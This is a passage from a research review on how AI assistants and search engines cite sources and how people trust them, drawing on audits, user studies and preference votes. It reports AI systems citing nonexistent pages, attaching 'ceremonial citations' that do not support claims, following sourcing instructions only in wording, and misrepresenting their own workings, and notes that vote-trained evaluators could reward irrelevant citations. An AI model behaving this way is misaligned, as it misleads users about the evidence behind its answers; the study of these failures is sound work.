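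When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, helpful assistants persuaded them 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, though Jones and colleagues do not treat this difference as a real advantage for the unhelpful assistants. People without feedback therefore kept accepting advice from an assistant that had been wrong every time. Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

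These conversational assistants displayed no reliability labels, but the same problem could affect labels. Someone who sees "supported" on 20 claims and opens none of the sources gets no feedback about whether the labels were right. Reading a source passage gives them some feedback, which is another reason to put the passage where people will read it.

### Whether faithful evidence leads to better decisions

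People often assume that an explanation is faithful. Before testing Theta, Kim and colleagues had 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine thought its responses explained, somewhat faithfully, how it had reached its answers. Some based this on the step-by-step format and others on the presence of sources. One said, "I would think of the citation itself as an explanation". Three people with more technical knowledge firmly rejected the idea that ChatGPT could explain how it reached its answers.

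Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, which a different model had written afterwards, but for 56.5% of R1's own chains of thought. A chain of thought isn't guaranteed to be faithful, but it at least comes from the model that gave the answer. The result fits Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that people's ratings measure plausibility and can't measure faithfulness.

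*Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to an experiment on faithfulness itself. The researchers had a model give either its reasons or deliberately false ones in a headline-writing scenario. When people ranked several responses, they trusted those with false explanations less. According to Palod and colleagues, people rated the two kinds as equally trustworthy when they saw them in isolation, which is how a reader would normally see the reason for a label.

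This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of faithfulness. The supposedly honest explanations may have been unfaithful too. The lying explanations may also have been less convincingly written, in which case people would have been responding to plausibility. The study also measured people's stated trust, not whether they accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones.

No experiment seems to have tested whether people decide differently when shown evidence known to be faithful than when shown equally plausible but unfaithful evidence. Comparing decisions about single claims wouldn't be enough, because a faithful citation and a post-rationalized one can look identical to a reader.

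Faithfulness could help people only by teaching them how a system behaves. To test this, researchers could show people a series of claims with either faithful or unfaithful evidence, then ask them to predict what the system would do if someone changed or removed a page. This would resemble Mayne and colleagues' prediction test, but with people as the observers. Researchers could then replace some documents with outdated ones and measure whether people who had seen faithful evidence were better at recognizing which new answers to reject.

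## Audits and usage records of deployed systems

In most experiments on labels and evidence, participants see prepared answers, often from a fictional assistant. Auditors put questions to commercial products and check the answers, while usage records show what people do when no researcher has set them a task. Both audits and usage records describe systems that people use, although audit results go out of date quickly as companies replace their models.

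### What products display

The most common form of evidence in these products is the inline citation, a link or numbered marker inside the answer. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) covers 712 queries on politics, health and the environment, each submitted to four AI search engines. Of the 2,848 responses, 91.2% contained inline citations, with an average of nine each. The average varies widely by product. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) reports 6.9 citations per answer for ChatGPT, 12.1 for Google's AI Overviews and 16.4 for Perplexity.

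According to Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, its Gemini assistant may provide links to "sources and related content", which can include websites, uploaded files and emails. If Gemini quotes a large amount of text from a web page, the list of sources will include that page. Google does not promise in this document that a linked page supports the sentence beside it, or that Gemini used the page to write the sentence.

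Gemini once had a feature much closer to a reliability label. When a user pressed a "double-check" button, Google searched the web for content related to the answer's statements and highlighted them. Google's *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, in a version from October 2024, explains the colours:

| Highlight | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Green | The search found content that is likely similar to the statement |
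| Orange | The search found content that is likely different, or found nothing relevant |
| None | There was too little information to evaluate the statement, or it wasn't meant as fact |

Orange therefore combined two kinds of failure that AttrScore labels separately, "contradictory" and "extrapolatory". The page linked to a green statement was evidence for the colour, but Google warned that it was "not necessarily" what Gemini had used to write the statement.

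Google seems to have dropped the feature. By October 2026, its help page on sources described only links, not a colour or score for individual statements. The help index still had a heading beginning with "Double-check", but no article about double-checking under it.

### How citations fail

A citation can lead to a page that doesn't exist, to a real page that doesn't support the claim, or to a page that supports a similar claim about something else. An assistant could make all three mistakes about the lighthouse:

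| Claim | Cited page | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1871 | An invented address on a history website | The page doesn't exist |
| It opened in 1871 | An article about the harbour's fishing fleet | The page doesn't give the date |
| The tower is 40 metres tall | A page about another lighthouse, which is 40 metres tall | The page supports a claim about a different tower |

#### Pages that don't exist

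Early chatbots often invented references. In *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024), researchers searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, and could not find over 40% of Claude's and Gemini's citations or 25.5% of ChatGPT's. OpenEvidence, a specialized medical system, invented none. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier audit of AI search engines, Liu, Zhang and Liang's *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), as evidence that such systems often fail to cite accurately.

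AI tools with web search still often misidentify sources. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a test of eight such tools by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism in early 2025. The researchers took excerpts from 200 news articles by 20 publishers and asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

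Of Grok 3's 200 responses, 154 cited URLs that led to error pages. More than half of Gemini's responses also had fabricated or broken links. An outsider can't easily tell a fabricated link from a broken one, because a publisher may have moved or deleted a page that once existed. Other tools linked to copies of articles on Yahoo News or AOL. Citing a copy can fully support a claim but still credit the wrong publisher.

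The 60% figure doesn't measure how often the tools get ordinary questions wrong, since people rarely ask a chatbot to identify an article from an excerpt. The researchers acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that they ran each query only once, although the tools' answers can change when a query is repeated.

#### Pages that don't support the claim

For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess 2,709 answers to news questions. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing was the most common cause, with significant problems in 31% of answers overall:

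| Assistant | Answers with significant sourcing problems |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| Copilot | 15% |
| Perplexity | 15% |

Some of these problems were citations that didn't support the claim. For example, Perplexity told the German broadcaster ARD that its news programme *Tagesschau* described Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, but the cited source contained no such description. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations".

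The figures also include answers with no usable source. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made a sourcing claim that was wrong or impossible to verify, often by naming a broadcaster without linking to it. The test may have encouraged this, because every question began with a request to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible. The EBU suspects that Gemini followed that instruction only in its wording. The broadcasters also had a stake in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their content.

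In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems of any kind fell from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one. The EBU (2025) wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but there seems to have been no new round in 2026. A separate audit by Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). That figure measures whether answers were true, so it can't show whether sourcing has improved since the EBU's study.

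Venkit and colleagues measured support statement by statement. They put 303 questions to nine search and "deep research" products, which search repeatedly and write long reports. The questions included 168 on debated issues and 135 from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. A language model split each answer into statements and judged whether each listed source supported each statement. This shows whether a citation is accurate, and also whether an unsupported statement could have been supported by another source on the list. The results from August 2025 for six of the products were:

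| Product | Relevant statements that no listed source supported | Citations that supported their statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5 web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

The two GPT-5 products differed more from each other than many rival products did, so a result for one mode is weak evidence about another mode from the same company. Listing more sources didn't guarantee better support. YouChat listed an average of 57 sources per answer but cited only about a third of them.

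The audit is better evidence of wide variation among products than of any exact rate of support. Perplexity's deep research answers averaged 30 statements and about six citations. Venkit and colleagues report that 58% of those citations were accurate, which is three or four per answer, but also that no source supported 97.5% of the relevant statements. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements that the judging model had classed as irrelevant, which seems unlikely. They also give Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3% in their text and 50.3% in their table. The judging model's assessments of support had a correlation of only 0.62 with human judgments on 100 test cases.

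#### Evidence about something else

*Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) studies medical answers that present evidence about one drug as evidence about another. A system might be asked about drug X, retrieve a real trial of drug Y, and report Y's results as X's. Each finding comes from a real document, so the answer can pass automatic checks for invented facts and citations. This resembles the case of Stephen Miller and the architect John Miller, where the passage matched the claim's wording but was about the wrong man.

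Caruzzo and colleagues measured how often this error occurred in a deployed system, using 740 drug-disease pairs. The rate was 7.8% overall and 13.6% for recently approved drugs. Newer drugs may be harder because fewer documents discuss them, which would leave more evidence about similar drugs in the search results. In a separate benchmark of 13 models, rates ranged from 8% to 87% under the conditions most likely to cause the error, and models trained for medicine reached 86.7%. The deployed system's 7.8% rate is therefore the better guide to ordinary use, though it describes only one system.

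When the researchers also removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the benchmark's documents, the models stopped attributing evidence to the wrong drug and made up claims instead. This suggests that the trial of drug Y did influence the original answer, so citing the trial could accurately show where the claim came from without supporting it. Checking that the evidence concerns the right drug caught 98.7% of these errors, and 97.0% of the answers it flagged were real errors. A developer could add this check without access to the answering model's internals.

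### Confidence in the wording

In the Tow Center's test, ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 responses. The assistants in the EBU study refused just 17 of 3,113 questions.

Cautiously worded answers could still be poorly supported. Venkit and colleagues called an answer to a debate question overconfident if it was one-sided and strongly confident in tone. None of Copilot Think Deeper's answers met that definition, but its listed sources supported fewer than one in ten of its relevant statements.

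### Tracing answers from outside

These audits can't establish whether citations are faithful, because outsiders usually can't see everything the system retrieved, and they can't remove one retrieved page and rerun the system. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites work by Strauss and colleagues that distinguishes the pages a system apparently visited from those it cited, and warns against treating citations as a complete record of retrieval. An outsider could upload documents, alter one and compare the answers, but that would test how a product uses uploaded files, not how it uses the web.

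Even a correct answer can have an unknown origin. In the Tow Center's test, Perplexity's free version identified all ten excerpts from paywalled *National Geographic* articles, although the publisher had blocked Perplexity's web crawler. Perplexity may have ignored the block or found the information on other sites, and it is impossible to tell which from the answers alone.

Missing citations are just as hard to interpret. *Synthetic Sources?* treats the 8.8% of responses without inline citations as a sign that models sometimes rely on internal knowledge, but a system could also read a page and fail to cite it. Asking the assistant wouldn't settle which happened. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini can misrepresent how it works, including how it cites sources.

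### How often people open sources

Outside the laboratory, people rarely open the links in AI summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analyzed the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025. TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%* reports that 12,593 of the 68,879 searches in those records produced an AI summary. People clicked a link inside the summary on only 1% of visits to those pages, according to figures quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*. The click rate was far higher in Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment with the fictional AI Theta.

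The 1% figure doesn't measure how often people checked answers they doubted, because many searches don't need checking and someone with doubts could click an ordinary search result instead. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits with a summary, compared with 15% of visits without one. Browsing records also don't show whether the summaries were correct, so they can't be used to tell whether people opened sources when a summary was wrong.

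Google shows summaries for some searches and not others, so differences between the searches could explain part of the gap between 8% and 15%. Agarwal and Sen avoided this problem in 2026 by randomly assigning 1,000 people to use Google with or without AI Overviews. MediaCat's *Study: Google AI Overviews slash clicks by 40%* reports that the summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% without making people more satisfied.

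Surveys give a higher figure. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, reports that one in four British ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The figure is a share of users rather than answers, so it could include someone who opens a link once a month. It is also self-reported.

### Preference for more citations

Records of people's votes between AI answers suggest that citations can win approval whether or not they support the claim. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public website where people asked their own questions, read answers from two anonymous AI systems with web search, and voted for the one they preferred. They collected about 12,000 votes on 13 models in seven weeks.

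The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the probability that one answer beats another. If d is the difference between the two answers on some feature, such as the number of citations, and β is the weight of that feature, then for otherwise equal answers:

P(the first answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

The number of citations had a positive weight of 0.209. For about 800 conversations, a language model also classified each cited page as supporting its claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. On the study's normalized scale, an advantage of one unit would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 57.2% for supporting citations and 56.7% for irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

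Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. Both the votes and Li and Aral's results with invented references are consistent with that, but the analysis of the votes is correlational. Answers with more citations may also contain more information, and people preferred longer answers. Mistakes by the model that classified the citations could have made the two weights look more alike than they are. A vote also shows only which answer someone preferred, not whether they believed its claims.

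The result still matters to developers who train or evaluate models on people's preferences. Miroyan and colleagues suggest using their data to build automatic evaluators that imitate human votes, possibly combined with checks on whether citations match claims. Without those checks, such an evaluator could reward a model for adding irrelevant citations.
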